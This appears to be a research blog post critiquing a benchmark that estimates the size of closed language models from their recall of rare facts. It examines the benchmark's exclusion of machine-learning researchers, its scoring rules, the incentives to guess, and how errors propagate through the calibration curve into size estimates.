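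Still, many of these authors are engineers who publish little, and their citation counts may be enough to predict their low scores. Li and Shi didn't test an equivalent group outside AI, such as the engineers behind a well-known processor. They also didn't compare research fields, so their results can't show whether an ordinary machine-learning researcher is better known than an ordinary architect with the same number of citations.

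Tools were usually better known than the people who made them. FlashAttention scored 94% and its creator Tri Dao 72%. Tianshou, a software library for reinforcement learning, scored 78%, while its creator Jiayi Weng scored 22%. His score was not far above the 16% average of six colleagues at OpenAI who had no famous tool. The pattern also held outside machine learning, where the data-publishing tool Datasette scored 100% and its creator Simon Willison 83%.

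These pairs also cast doubt on part of Li's explanation. Li suggests that each document about a tool names its maker. But when Li and Shi asked models about the coding tool Cursor, no answer named its co-founder Aman Sanger, and only 22% of answers about the software framework LangChain named Harrison Chase. The answers were limited to about 150 words, so models may have left out names they knew. Still, if documents about tools often omit the maker too, a popular method adds fewer documents that name its maker than its popularity would suggest.

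The choice of pairs favours the tools. Another commenter in *NameRank the Model Knows Your Project Not You* observes that anyone who starts from well-known projects should expect their makers to be less well known, just as the parents of very tall people tend to be shorter than their children. A randomly chosen project might well be more obscure than its maker. This weakens the claim that tools outrank people, but not the finding that people with well-known tools outscore ordinary researchers.

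The effect of where researchers work could also be mistaken for an effect of their field. In Li and Shi's data, computer-science faculty in the United States averaged 64% and those in China 33%, though the Chinese group had only eight people. Even among researchers with similar citation counts, those at MIT and Berkeley were better known than those at UC San Diego and UC Irvine. If machine-learning researchers are more likely to work at the most written-about universities, some of their apparent advantage comes from their universities.

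There is stronger evidence that creating a named tool makes researchers better known than that working in machine learning does. Both effects could exist, but if machine-learning researchers create popular tools more often than architects do, they will be better known on average even if those without a tool gain nothing from the field. Separating the two effects would require comparing researchers from both fields who have no well-known tool, have similar citation counts and work at similar universities.

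### Beyond computer science

In *Remembering Unequally*, Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025) asked three models to list the co-authors of each of 1,596 researchers, and scored each answer by the share of real co-authors whose surnames appeared in it. The researchers came from eight world regions and ten broad fields, from clinical medicine to economics. All had more than 100 citations, with half drawn from the most-cited quarter and half from the least-cited quarter.

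| Model | Highly cited researchers | Less cited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 70% | 35% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 63% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49% | 32% |

These scores use OpenAlex as the record of real co-authors. They are generous because Kalhor and Mashhadi counted similar surnames as matches. Their threshold was 60% similarity, so "Wang" matched "Yang", which shares three of its four letters. With a 90% threshold, DeepSeek R1 still scored higher for highly cited researchers (33%) than for the others (10%), and the relative gap was wider.

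One proposed explanation for the gap is reference lists. Each time someone cites a paper, its authors' names appear together in another document, so the co-authors of highly cited people appear more often in training data. But every discipline has reference lists, so at equal citation counts they would favour one field only if the papers citing its work were easier to obtain.

DeepSeek R1 and Mixtral showed the gap in all ten fields when Kalhor and Mashhadi used OpenAlex as the record of co-authors. When they used Google Scholar instead, clinical medicine was the main exception. But Google Scholar lists only about 15 co-authors per person, compared with 172 in OpenAlex, and the two lists barely overlap, so the exception may reflect the choice of database more than anything about medicine.

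If models had learned a lot about even the obscure researchers in a field, the gap between its highly cited and less cited members should be small. In information and communication technologies, the category that covers computing, DeepSeek R1 and Mixtral showed a clear gap with both databases. Llama 4 Scout showed a weaker one, but it gave fewer names than the prompt asked for. So less cited researchers in computing as a whole don't seem to have the advantage that Li's audit reports for machine learning. But machine learning is only one part of computing, and averaging over the whole category could easily hide an advantage confined to it.

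## How one benchmark samples researchers and drops machine learning

Li excludes machine-learning researchers from Incompressible Knowledge Probes, although the evidence that they are over-represented is weak. Whether this helps depends on how the benchmark selects researchers, grades answers and rates the difficulty of questions.

The benchmark came out in April 2026, and Li had revised it substantially by July. It has 1,400 questions in seven difficulty tiers of 200. GPT-5 generated 401 of them. About 82% of its suggestions belonged in the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty Li requested, because a model can only generate questions about facts it has learned. Another 97 questions are handwritten or come from earlier versions. The remaining 902, including every question in the three hardest tiers, come from databases. Of these, 557 come from Wikidata, a free collection of facts linked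 to Wikipedia, and 345 from records of computer scientists.

About a quarter of all the probes are about researchers, but in the three hardest tiers the share is 43% (259 of 600). The rule for which researchers to include therefore matters most where the benchmark tests the rarest facts.

### From a bibliography to a question

Li drew researchers from two bibliographic databases, DBLP and OpenAlex, by number of citations. One of Li's worked examples is Janick Edinger, whose question ended up in tier 6, for which Li targeted researchers with 50 to 500 citations.

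Li then assigned each researcher a field based on where their five most-cited papers had appeared. A lookup table maps conferences to fields, with SOSP and OSDI counted as operating systems, SIGCOMM as networking and CRYPTO as security. This method placed Edinger in distributed systems. Li excluded researchers whose five papers fall into three or more unrelated fields.

The question asks for Edinger's subfield within computer science and for one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with Edinger's work. Li added the second request because a model that had never come across a researcher could otherwise earn full credit by naming a popular field. The question also invites the model to admit that it doesn't know the person.

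To check the answers, Li compiled a record for each researcher. It contains:

- the main field and up to three neighbouring fields that also count as right
- one or two institutions
- five or six conferences or journals
- the five most frequent co-authors
- the five top papers
- names of systems, which a program picks out of the titles of the ten most-cited papers

The acceptable evidence for Dan Schatzberg, another researcher in the set, includes the systems TMO and EbbRT, the conferences ASPLOS and ISCA, and the organizations Boston University and Meta.

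### Marking the answer

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, compares each answer with the record and chooses one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | What the answer contains | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly correct | An accepted field and at least one matching item from the record | 1 |
| Weakly correct | An accepted field but no matching item, or a matching item with a closely related field | 0.5 |
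| Refusal | An admission that the model doesn't know | 0 |
| Wrong | Another field, or invented details | 0 (originally −1) |

Li estimates from a manual check that the judge misreads answers in 0.1–0.2% of cases. This estimate doesn't include errors in the records.

Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o answered that they didn't know Edinger. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro named distributed systems, along with related topics such as edge computing, and Li lists both answers as correct. But neither answer, as printed, names a paper, system, institution or co-author, so under the rules each should get half a point. Li shortened some of the printed answers, which may be why these details are missing. The answers may also date from when the question asked only for a field.

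It is unclear whether the benchmark still awards half points. They appear in Li's scoring table, but the abstract defines accuracy as the fraction of facts answered correctly. The public code repository, Pine AI's *IKP* (2026), describes four verdicts for researcher questions in one place, but its tool for rerunning single questions uses only "correct", "wrong" and "refusal". Stanford AIMS's *IKP*, an entry in a catalogue of AI benchmarks, records every answer as 1 or 0. A model that names the right field and nothing else could therefore get full credit, half credit or none, depending on which scores one uses.

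The way Li made the benchmark may explain these contradictions. In a reply to *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li wrote that AI agents had generated the paper, code, dataset and website in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them before release.

A model's overall accuracy is the average of its seven tier scores. Each tier has 200 probes, so full credit for Edinger raises the tier 6 score by half a percentage point and overall accuracy by about 0.07 percentage points.

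### Six models decide what is hard

Citations guided the search for researchers, but Li assigned tiers by putting every candidate question to six landmark models, ordered from weakest to strongest. A question's tier depends on which model is the first to answer it correctly.

| Tier | First landmark to answer correctly | Citations aimed for | Researcher probes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | – | 0 | The capital of Norway |
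| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | – | 0 | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 5,000–50,000 | 35 | The year of the Battle of Hastings |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 5,000–50,000 | 51 | Peter Druschel's field |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 500–5,000 | 100 | The year Eliot, Maine, was founded |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50–500 | 59 | Jeffrey Helt's field |
| 7 | None | 10–50 | 100 | The country where Tadekho Hill lies |

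Li discards a question as probably ambiguous if a weaker landmark gets it right and a stronger one misses it. This removes about 15% of candidates. Edinger's question is in tier 6 because Gemini 3.1 Pro answered it correctly and the five weaker landmarks didn't.

The final tiers match their citation targets poorly. Tier 7 was intended for researchers with 10 to 50 citations, but its median is 325. Only 36 people in the whole set have fewer than 100 citations, so at least 64 of the 100 researchers in tier 7 have 100 or more.

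This weakens the case for dropping machine learning. In the earlier example of two researchers with 300 citations each, the designer sorted facts by citations and put one with 600 mentions in the same class as one with 60. Sorting by the landmarks would usually separate them. If Qwen 3 32B could answer the question about the machine-learning researcher, that question would go into tier 3 with others that a 32-billion-parameter model can answer, while the question about the architect might go into tier 6. An over-represented field would then supply more easy questions and fewer hard ones, but each question would still be in roughly the right tier.

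The landmarks can't correct for large differences in how much machine-learning text models were trained on. A question that was hard for the landmarks may be easy for a model whose developer trained it heavily on machine-learning blogs. Four of the six landmarks belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the lower tiers depend heavily on what one company put in its training data.

A question can also land in the wrong tier by chance, since its tier depends on a handful of answers. The question about the computer scientist Ivan Beschastnikh went into tier 7 because no landmark answered it correctly, yet 64% of the 201 models Li tested got it right. Li counts nine questions in that tier that more than a quarter of models can answer.

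An error in the record has a similar effect, because it makes an easy question look hard. When Li corrected the expected answers to five Wikidata questions in tier 7, all five moved down to tier 5.

### What the filter removes

In Li's appendix, the contamination filter uses labels to drop "researchers whose primary subfield is machine learning, deep learning, or reinforcement learning". The main text describes the filter more broadly, as removing questions from "machine-learning or AI subfields".

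The two versions of the rule would leave different people in the benchmark, and the benchmark matches the narrower version in the appendix. Li keeps natural language processing and computer vision, which are usually counted as parts of AI, along with information retrieval and data mining, which also use a lot of machine learning. These four fields supply 29 of the 345 researchers, or 8%.

Li keeps 14 fields in all, and the six largest account for four-fifths of the researchers.

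Li also removes questions a model could answer by following a rule, such as arithmetic on dates. Li adds an identifying detail to Wikidata questions because a name like "Putnam" could refer to a town in Connecticut or a county in Florida. The added detail often makes a question easier. About 30% of the tier 7 questions that received one moved to tier 5.

A separate filter removes researchers whose names are likely to be shared, such as two-character Chinese names and names with only an initial before the surname. It missed many. Sixteen names in tier 7 belonged to chemists, virologists, radiologists and others with no computer-science namesake in the database, and Li replaced them. The later check removed 59 researchers with shared names. *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* had flagged 86, using a lower citation threshold for the namesake. The check was part of a wider clean-up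 that cut the benchmark from 1,400 probes to 1,311, though the Stanford AIMS catalogue still lists 1,400.

### Too much exposure, or too easy to guess?

Li gives two reasons for the filter. When describing it, Li writes that machine-learning researchers' own work makes up a disproportionate share of leading models' training corpora, which inflates accuracy. In the theory section, Li writes that these researchers' field is "trivially predictable from venue co-occurrence", meaning that a model can infer it from the conferences that appear alongside their names.

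These problems need different remedies. A better measure of rarity would correct for extra exposure, but the field would still be easy to guess. Asking for something harder to guess would fix that but leave the extra exposure, as in the example of the two researchers.

Li's account of extra exposure also draws a doubtful distinction between knowing rare facts and memorising the training set, which machine-learning questions mix up, according to the appendix. Every correct answer in this benchmark is supposed to come from memorising the training set, whether it concerns a machine-learning paper or a bridge in Latvia. Facts about machine learning may be less rare than they look, but the landmark tiers already correct for much of that.

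The argument from conferences has a different weakness because it applies to every field. A model that has seen a name beside SIGCOMM can infer that the person works in networking as easily as it can infer machine learning from NeurIPS, the best-known machine learning conference. Li assigned the labels in much the same way. A model that connects a person with a conference has also learned something about that person, even if it has never seen a description of their field.

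Machine learning differs more clearly from other fields when a model knows nothing about a researcher and guesses a popular one. Two of Li's examples look like this. GPT-4o-mini said that Zhongzhi Luan, whose expected field is computer architecture, worked on artificial intelligence, particularly machine learning and data mining. It also placed Geoffrey Ye Li, a wireless communications researcher, in machine learning. Li's paper suggests that the model confused Geoffrey Ye Li with researchers around Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, but it could equally have been guessing. If either researcher had worked in machine learning, the same answer would have named the right field.

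Two hand-picked examples can't show how often models do this. They do show why a benchmark full of machine-learning researchers might reward it.

### How far the second part of the question helps

Asking for a paper, system, institution or co-author directly reduces what a model can gain by guessing. A model that always answers "machine learning" gets at most half a point for each machine-learning researcher, unless it also guesses a matching detail. If naming only the field earned no points, such guessing would be little reason to exclude machine learning.

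The remedy still has a loophole, because the judge accepts a conference as evidence even though the question doesn't require one. "Machine learning, with papers at NeurIPS" would be true of a great many people in the field, so a model could earn a full point by guessing the field and then adding a conference that follows almost automatically from it. This would work in other fields too. A model that guessed "computer architecture" could easily add ISCA, one of the two conferences in Schatzberg's record. Removing conferences from the accepted evidence would close the loophole without removing any researchers. Large employers are a smaller problem of the same kind, since a model might guess Google or Meta and be right.

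Even with machine learning dropped, a model can still sometimes guess a researcher's field. Of the researchers Li kept, 62 work in computer security, so a model that always gave that answer would name the right main field 18% of the time. Because that answer earns half points, the model would get 9% of the available marks on these questions without knowing anything about any of the researchers.

Measured in bits, a researcher's field is also a small piece of information compared with a founding year, with or without machine learning. Li estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits to store, because there are roughly 500 plausible years. Naming one of 14 equally common fields would take 3.8 bits, and the uneven sizes of the fields in this set reduce that to about 3.3. A researcher question is hard mostly because of the paper or system.

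The revised scoring makes guessing more attractive than it was. Under the original rules, a wrong answer cost a point and a correct field without evidence earned half a point. If a share *p* of the researchers worked in machine learning, a model that always answered "machine learning" would score on average

0.5*p* − (1 − *p*)

points per question, which is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds. The revised rules remove the penalty, so the average is 0.5*p*, which is positive for any *p* above zero. With a third of the researchers in machine learning, the constant guess would have averaged −0.5 points under the original rules and would average +0.17 now.

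The original penalty was weaker than this in practice, because the code raised negative tier scores to zero. Even so, removing the penalty strengthened the guessing argument for the filter, but Li's explanation of the filter stayed the same.

The gain from guessing would also differ between companies' models. When Google's smaller Gemma models failed on questions from the three hardest tiers, they answered wrongly 89–97% of the time and declined to answer the rest. Anthropic's Claude models answered wrongly in about 11% of their failures. If naming a popular field earned half a point, guessing would therefore help Gemma far more than Claude, even if the two had stored the same facts.

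Guessing might explain why no machine-learning researcher in Li's audit had a recognition rate below 43%. If four in ten models answered "machine learning" whenever they were asked about an unfamiliar computer scientist, and naming the field counted as recognition, every machine-learning researcher would have a rate of at least 40%, however obscure. Researchers in less popular fields would have no such minimum.

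Li doesn't say whether the recognition rates count answers that name only a field, so this is only a possibility. Tri Dao's scores are consistent with it, at 100% in the audit but 72% in Li and Shi's study, which required a specific fact. However, the two studies used different sets of models, which could explain some or all of the difference.

### Machine-learning researchers who got through

The audit's machine-learning column lists six people, including Tri Dao and A. Gu (presumably Albert Gu, who developed the Mamba model design with Dao). Elsewhere, Li reports a 57% recognition rate for Eric Mitchell, who led the work on DPO, a method of training language models on people's preferences. If the filter removed everyone known for machine learning, none of these researchers should be in the benchmark.

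It isn't certain that all six people from the audit are among the 345 researchers, since Li doesn't say outright that the audit drew only on that set. The 14 fields in Li's table contain 342 researchers, which leaves three whose field isn't listed. If all six are among the 345, at least three of them must have one of the 14 permitted labels.

A machine learning researcher could pass the filter because it checks only one label, which depends on where the researcher published. For example, someone might be best known for papers on faster ways to train neural networks on thousands of chips. If most of those papers appeared at OSDI, the lookup table would class the researcher under operating systems, and the filter would not remove them. It might still drop another researcher who published similar work at NeurIPS.

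The paper doesn't give the labels for Dao and Gu. If they are in the benchmark, the probe file that Pine AI released should show their labels, because the expected answer to each researcher question is the person's field.

A misleading label could also distort the score in the opposite direction from the one Li worries about. If the record for our imaginary researcher accepted only "operating systems", a model that correctly answered "machine learning" would get no credit. The researcher would look obscure, and the question would move to a harder tier. The list of neighbouring fields is meant to prevent this, but it works only if it includes machine learning. Dao's record probably accepts machine learning, either as the main label or as a neighbouring field, because a recognition rate of 100% would be hard to reach if the judge rejected the field most people would name.

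These gaps matter because the filter was meant to catch people about whom models have more information than their citations suggest. It seems to have missed Dao, the creator of FlashAttention and as clear an example as any in the audit, even though it removes little-known doctoral students who publish at NeurIPS.

### A comparison nobody has published

Li reports how many candidates the ambiguity test removed but not how many the contamination filter removed, so the filter could have excluded ten machine-learning researchers or several hundred. Li also asserts that machine-learning questions inflate accuracy but does not measure by how much, since neither the main text nor the appendices on method compare results with and without the filter.

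Li examined other design choices more closely, recalculating the results with five different penalties for wrong answers, with and without raising negative tier scores to zero, and with separate calibration curves for two types of model.

It would be cheap to compare the filtered questions with new ones about machine-learning researchers. Pine AI says asking a model all 1,400 questions costs between $0.10 and $3. At the top price, a hundred new questions would cost about 21 cents per model, or $43 for all 201 models. The repository also keeps earlier versions of the probes and lists of candidates, which may include some of the people the filter removed.

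The new questions would have to go through the same landmarks. Someone could then compare each model's accuracy on machine-learning researchers with its accuracy on other researchers in the same tier. If the filter is unnecessary, the two should be about equal for most models. If some models did much better on machine learning than their other answers would predict, that would suggest uneven exposure or a habit of guessing the field. Scoring the named paper or system separately from the field would help distinguish these explanations.

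## How much an over-represented field can distort a score

Even without such a comparison, we can estimate roughly how much machine-learning researchers could affect the result, because Li's formula for converting accuracy into a size estimate is public.

### From accuracy to parameter count

Li tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line to their scores. In the revised benchmark, this calibration curve is

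*A* = 0.159 log₁₀ *N* + 0.242

Here *A* is overall accuracy, written as a fraction, and *N* is the number of parameters in billions. A model ten times as large scores about 16 percentage points higher. To estimate the size of a model whose developer keeps it secret, Li solves the equation for *N*:

*N* = 10^((*A* − 0.242) / 0.159)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives 10^(0.584/0.159) = 10^3.67, or about 4,700 billion parameters.

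Because accuracy is in the exponent, a small error in accuracy causes a large error in the estimate. One extra percentage point of accuracy raises the estimate by 16%, and five extra points multiply it by 10^(0.05/0.159), or about 2.1. These factors are the same for small and large models.

### An illustration

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Li had used no contamination filter and a fifth of the researcher probes in tiers 5 to 7 were about machine learning. Suppose also that one developer trained a model on far more machine-learning text than anyone else, so the model scored 30 percentage points higher on those probes than its size would predict.

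The three tiers contain 100, 59 and 100 researcher probes, so about 52 would cover machine learning. A 30-point advantage on those 52 would add 15 to 16 correct answers. Across 1,400 probes, that would raise overall accuracy by 1.1 points and the size estimate by about 17%, so a model with one trillion parameters would appear to have about 1.17 trillion.

More generally, if a share *f* of these researcher probes is about machine learning and the model's advantage on them is *g*, the estimate is too high by a factor of 10^(1.16*fg*). The table shows this factor for several values of *f* and *g*.

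| Share of probes about machine learning | 10-point advantage | 30-point advantage | 50-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| 20% | 1.06 | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| 50% | 1.14 | 1.49 | 1.95 |
| 100% | 1.31 | 2.23 | 3.82 |

If the 30-point advantage applied to every researcher probe in the three tiers, the estimate would roughly double.

The strongest models have less room to gain. GPT-5.5 already answers 95% of tier 5 correctly, so it could gain at most about 5 points there. If it gained the full 30 points in the other two tiers, its estimate would be about 12% too high rather than 17%.

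The illustration's 30-point advantage requires one model to know machine-learning researchers much better than other models of its size do. In Li's audit, models recognised little-cited machine-learning researchers far more often than most researchers with similar citation counts, which may make 30 points sound modest. But those recognition rates are averages over many models, so they suggest only that models in general know machine-learning researchers better.

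The same arithmetic applies to fields that Li kept. Computer security makes up 18% of the researcher probes, nearly the share assumed here for machine learning, so a model trained on an unusually large amount of security text could gain almost as much.

### If every model has read the same text

The main objection to the filter applies if machine-learning facts are more common than citations suggest, but equally so in every developer's training corpus. The landmark models would then also answer the questions more easily, which would move many of the questions into easier tiers. Any remaining advantage would also raise the scores of the models Li used to fit the calibration curve.

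If every model's accuracy rises by the same amount *d*, the fitted line becomes *A* = 0.159 log₁₀ *N* + 0.242 + *d*. A model that used to score *A* now scores *A* + *d*, and its estimated size is

*N* = 10^((*A* + *d* − 0.242 − *d*) / 0.159)

The two *d*s cancel, and the estimate is the same as before.

In practice, extra text would help some sizes of model more than others, because the smallest models can't store the facts and the largest may know them already. This would change the slope of the line as well as its height. The change does little harm within the range of sizes Li tested, because the line still describes models that share the advantage. Estimates above that range are riskier, because the top of the line is based only on DeepSeek V4 Pro and the trillion-parameter Kimi models, and GPT-5.5 is estimated to be about three times the size of the largest of them.

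An estimate is biased when a model was trained on more or less text about a field than the calibration models were. If its advantage is *d*₁ and theirs is *d*₂, the estimate is off by a factor of 10^((*d*₁ − *d*₂)/0.159). The error can go in either direction, so a model trained on little machine-learning text would look smaller than it is.

All the calibration models have published weights, but most of the models whose size people want to know are closed. If companies with closed models, as a group, trained on more machine-learning text than the developers of the calibration models did, the size estimates for their models would all be too high, but comparisons between them would still be fair. Li acknowledges that the method assumes roughly similar training across developers. That assumption applies to every subject in the benchmark, so excluding one field does little to ensure that it holds.

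### Where exposure could differ

**Training date.** Claude Opus 3's training data ends in August 2023 and Claude Opus 4.7's in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* Machine learning grew quickly between those dates, so a doctoral student with a handful of mentions in the older corpus could have hundreds in the newer one. The difference would be smaller in a slower-growing field. When a developer doesn't disclose the date, outsiders can estimate it by testing the model on recent events, as *LLMLagBench* (2025) does.

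Li tested whether models released later scored higher on the benchmark as a whole. Among 100 open models, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sturb and LawrenceC also found no clear trend when they reanalysed the first version of the benchmark.

Over 29 months, 0.13 points a month would add up to 3.8 points, enough to multiply a size estimate by 1.7. The upper end of Li's confidence interval, 0.33 points a month, would multiply the estimate by four. The test could reject the rapid improvement seen on reasoning benchmarks, which was Li's purpose, but it can't rule out an effect larger than the one in the illustration. Because Li had already removed machine learning, the test also couldn't show whether newer models have improved more in that field than in others.

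**Data selection.** Two developers can start with the same web pages and keep very different parts of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that commonly used quality filters would have removed 80–88% of its developers' web text in each of three categories (science and engineering, code, and mathematics), or about 1.8 trillion tokens in all. The developers used separate filters for each category instead. A developer who skips the common filters could therefore begin with five to eight times as much of this text as one who uses them.

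These categories include tutorials and code documentation, which Li thinks spread the names of machine-learning researchers. But the report doesn't count machine-learning pages separately, and developers can also get code and papers from sources other than web crawls.

Published corpora differ in subject too. *CuraWeb* (2026) compared samples of 50 million documents and found that Dolma 3 leaned towards technology and entertainment, which together made up 26.4% of it. Two other corpora leaned mainly towards arts and entertainment. But more technology in a corpus doesn't guarantee a high score. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 models on Dolma 3, and Li's curve puts the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 at only 12 billion parameters.

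It is harder to say how much such differences affect recall. *Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (2026) compared three models of about 7 billion parameters in three subject areas. The Qwen model's recall was higher than the DeepSeek model's by 5.5 points in one area, 0.4 in another and 8.5 in the third, so one model's lead over another can vary by about 8 points between subjects. If the advantage in the illustration is 8 points instead of 30, the error falls from 17% to 4%.

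*LLMpedia* (2026) seems to show a much bigger divergence, but its measure is a poor guide to how differently models would answer the same questions. Three models each wrote an encyclopedia, starting from the same subject and following links to new ones, and only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three. The paper attributes this to real differences in the models' knowledge, since variation between repeated runs didn't account for it. But a model may have plenty of knowledge about a subject missing from its encyclopedia, and early choices of links led the three encyclopedias in different directions.

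The clearest example of uneven exposure comes from Korean. On *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a test of facts about Korea, a 14-billion-parameter Korean model scored 32.6, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 15.7. Another Korean model, with only 2.1 billion parameters, beat the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 by 15.3 to 10.6. Anyone who estimated size from these scores would mistake the smaller model in each pair for the larger. The Korean models probably did better because their developers used a larger share of Korean text in training, although few developers publish the exact mix.

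Here the whole test fell within the over-represented area. In Li's benchmark, machine learning would be a small part of the total, so even a difference this large would have a limited effect. Language could still affect the researcher probes, which are in English, because a developer who uses more Chinese text and less English may include fewer of the English tutorials and blog posts that name researchers.

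Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models and can repeat a fact in many different wordings. *AFCS* (2026) describes a method for generating such text around individual facts. After training on 20 billion tokens of this text, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 8 points higher on PopQA, a test that includes many obscure subjects, and about 3 points higher on two versions of SimpleQA, another factual test, without any increase in model size.

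Points on PopQA don't convert into points on Li's benchmark. But if rewriting documents raised a model's score on Li's benchmark by 8 points, the model would look 3.2 times its real size. Whether this amounts to uneven exposure to machine learning depends on which documents the developer rewrites. Rewriting a large collection of AI papers would create the kind of bias Li fears, while rewriting Wikipedia would inflate scores on other questions.

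None of these examples measures how much better models recall machine-learning researchers than researchers in other fields, so the 30-point advantage remains a guess, and probably a high one. According to the Stanford AIMS catalogue, the benchmark's question-by-question results have been released, so one could at least test statistically for uneven exposure among the fields Li kept.

### The filter and the other sources of error

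The 90% prediction interval for Li's estimates is a factor of about 3.2 either way, or 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. An error of a factor of 3.2 corresponds to 8 points of accuracy. For the researcher probes in tiers 5 to 7 to produce that error, a model would need a 43-point advantage on every one of them. A 17% error in a single model's estimated size would be too small to detect.

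A bias still matters despite the interval. If all of one company's models had been trained on more text about a field, testing more of them wouldn't average out the resulting error. But the interval already accounts for some uneven exposure, because the calibration models also differ in their training text, which is part of why they scatter around the line.

Choices about scoring have mattered far more. The original scoring penalised wrong answers but raised negative tier scores to zero, which mostly helped small models because they often guess on hard questions. This floor brought small models' overall scores closer to those of large models, flattening the calibration curve. On a flatter curve, each point of accuracy corresponds to a larger increase in model size. When Sturb and LawrenceC removed the floor, the increase in size corresponding to five extra points fell from a factor of 2.2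 to 1.5.

They also removed 131 questions that seemed ambiguous or had wrong answers. These included the 86 researcher probes with shared names, which made up 24.9% of all researcher probes. Together, the two changes cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 4.0 trillion to 1.1 trillion.

These corrected figures may be no more accurate. Without the floor, the curve fitted the known models less well, and the prediction interval widened from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7. One commenter objected that since any scoring formula is arbitrary, there was little reason to prefer one that predicts worse. Sturb and LawrenceC warned readers not to take 1.5 trillion as a confident estimate. They meant to show that a reasonable change in method could change the answer more than sixfold.

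Li agreed and replied with results for 12 combinations of penalty, floor and calibration models. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and Li concluded that "no single point estimate is honest". Li also wrote that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

In Li's analysis, removing the floor alone lowered the figure for GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning from the original 8.8 trillion to 1.9 trillion. Removing the flawed questions lowered it further to about 1.5 trillion, a factor of roughly 1.3. Adding or dropping machine learning would probably have an effect closer to that of the second correction, because it also changes which questions count.

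The mix of questions can matter more than this. Li reported that using only the Wikidata questions, under the original scoring, raised the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 41 trillion to about 163 trillion. Neither number is believable, partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the landmark that defined tier 6. Still, replacing the whole mix of questions quadrupled the estimate, so the choice of subjects can matter.

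The revised version drops the penalty, so the floor no longer matters, and reports a range for each closed model. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, about three times the figure from the reanalysis. It also removes 89 ambiguous questions, which changed the estimates for leading models by less than 5%.

Dropping the penalty created a different problem, because declining to answer now scores no better than a wrong guess. Under the revised rules, GPT-4.1, which almost always guesses, appears to have 2.2 trillion parameters, four times as many as the more cautious Claude Opus 4.7. If each wrong answer loses a point and the floor is in place, both appear to have 1.2 trillion.

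The table compares the illustration with some of these effects.

| Change | Effect on the size estimate |
|---|---|
| Leaving out 89 ambiguous questions (revised version, leading models) | Less than 5% |
| Machine-learning illustration | 17% higher |
| Adding a one-point penalty for wrong answers (Claude Opus 4.7) | 2.2 times higher |
| Removing the floor and flawed questions (first version, GPT-5.5) | 6.6 times lower |
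| Letting the model reason before it answers (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 12 times higher |

The last row is the most extreme. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the curve gives 181 billion when it answers directly and 2.2 trillion when it reasons first. Researchers who want better size estimates would gain more from understanding that gap than from debating whether to exclude machine learning.

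### Size estimates from famous texts

Another way to reduce uneven exposure is to test models on text that every developer has almost certainly used. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) used 37 famous works, including *Hamlet*, *Alice in Wonderland* and the United States Constitution. Each model received fragments of 4 to 24 tokens and had to supply the next word, and larger models were right more often.

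Nikolić combined the results for each model into a single index, *z*, and fitted a curve to 19 models with between 8 and 405 billion parameters:

*N* = 41.18 × e^(0.62*z*)

All 19 are dense models, which use all their parameters for every word. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two. Half the predicted size is therefore a cautious lower bound. A second lower bound is the size of the largest dense model that the tested model clearly beats, and Nikolić reports the higher of the two.

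Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each word, which makes their size harder to measure this way. For 16 such models of known size, the bound ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size.

The table compares Nikolić's bounds for some closed models with the sizes that Li's revised curve gives for their scores without extended reasoning.

| Model | Lower bound from famous texts | Estimate from Li's curve |
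|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1,300 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1,100 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2,200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35 billion | 78 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 billion | 28 billion |

The second method gives only lower bounds, so it can't rule out Li's higher estimates. It also can't give a bound above 405 billion parameters, because no larger dense model was available for comparison. But the two methods conflict on Claude Haiku 4.5, where Li's curve gives a size below the second method's estimated minimum. They also disagree about whether the model is larger or smaller than the one it replaced. Nikolić attributes the drop in Li's estimate to the newer model refusing more often, which matters less when the task is only to continue a sentence.

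Nikolić also tested whether exposure to the famous texts is even. If it is, models of all sizes should agree on which texts are easy. The average rank correlation across all pairs of 56 models was 0.906 for the 37 famous texts but only 0.428 for four recent, obscure works. With four texts, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8, so chance alone could explain much of the difference. Still, the difference is what one would expect if nearly all developers train on the same famous works but on different obscure ones.

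The result raises a doubt about Li's filter. If heavy coverage makes exposure more even, models may differ less in their knowledge of machine learning than in their knowledge of computer architecture. The comparison is inconclusive, because a little-known doctoral student is quoted far less widely than *Hamlet*. But the more text every corpus contains about machine learning, the less reason there is to expect the field to favour one model over another.

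## Leaked test questions: how they are found and what they add to a score

Test leakage occurs when a benchmark's own questions or answers appear in the training corpus, so it is a different problem from uneven exposure, which comes from the corpus's ordinary text. Excluding machine learning from a test does not prevent leaks, which can affect questions about any field, so test designers need other ways to find them.

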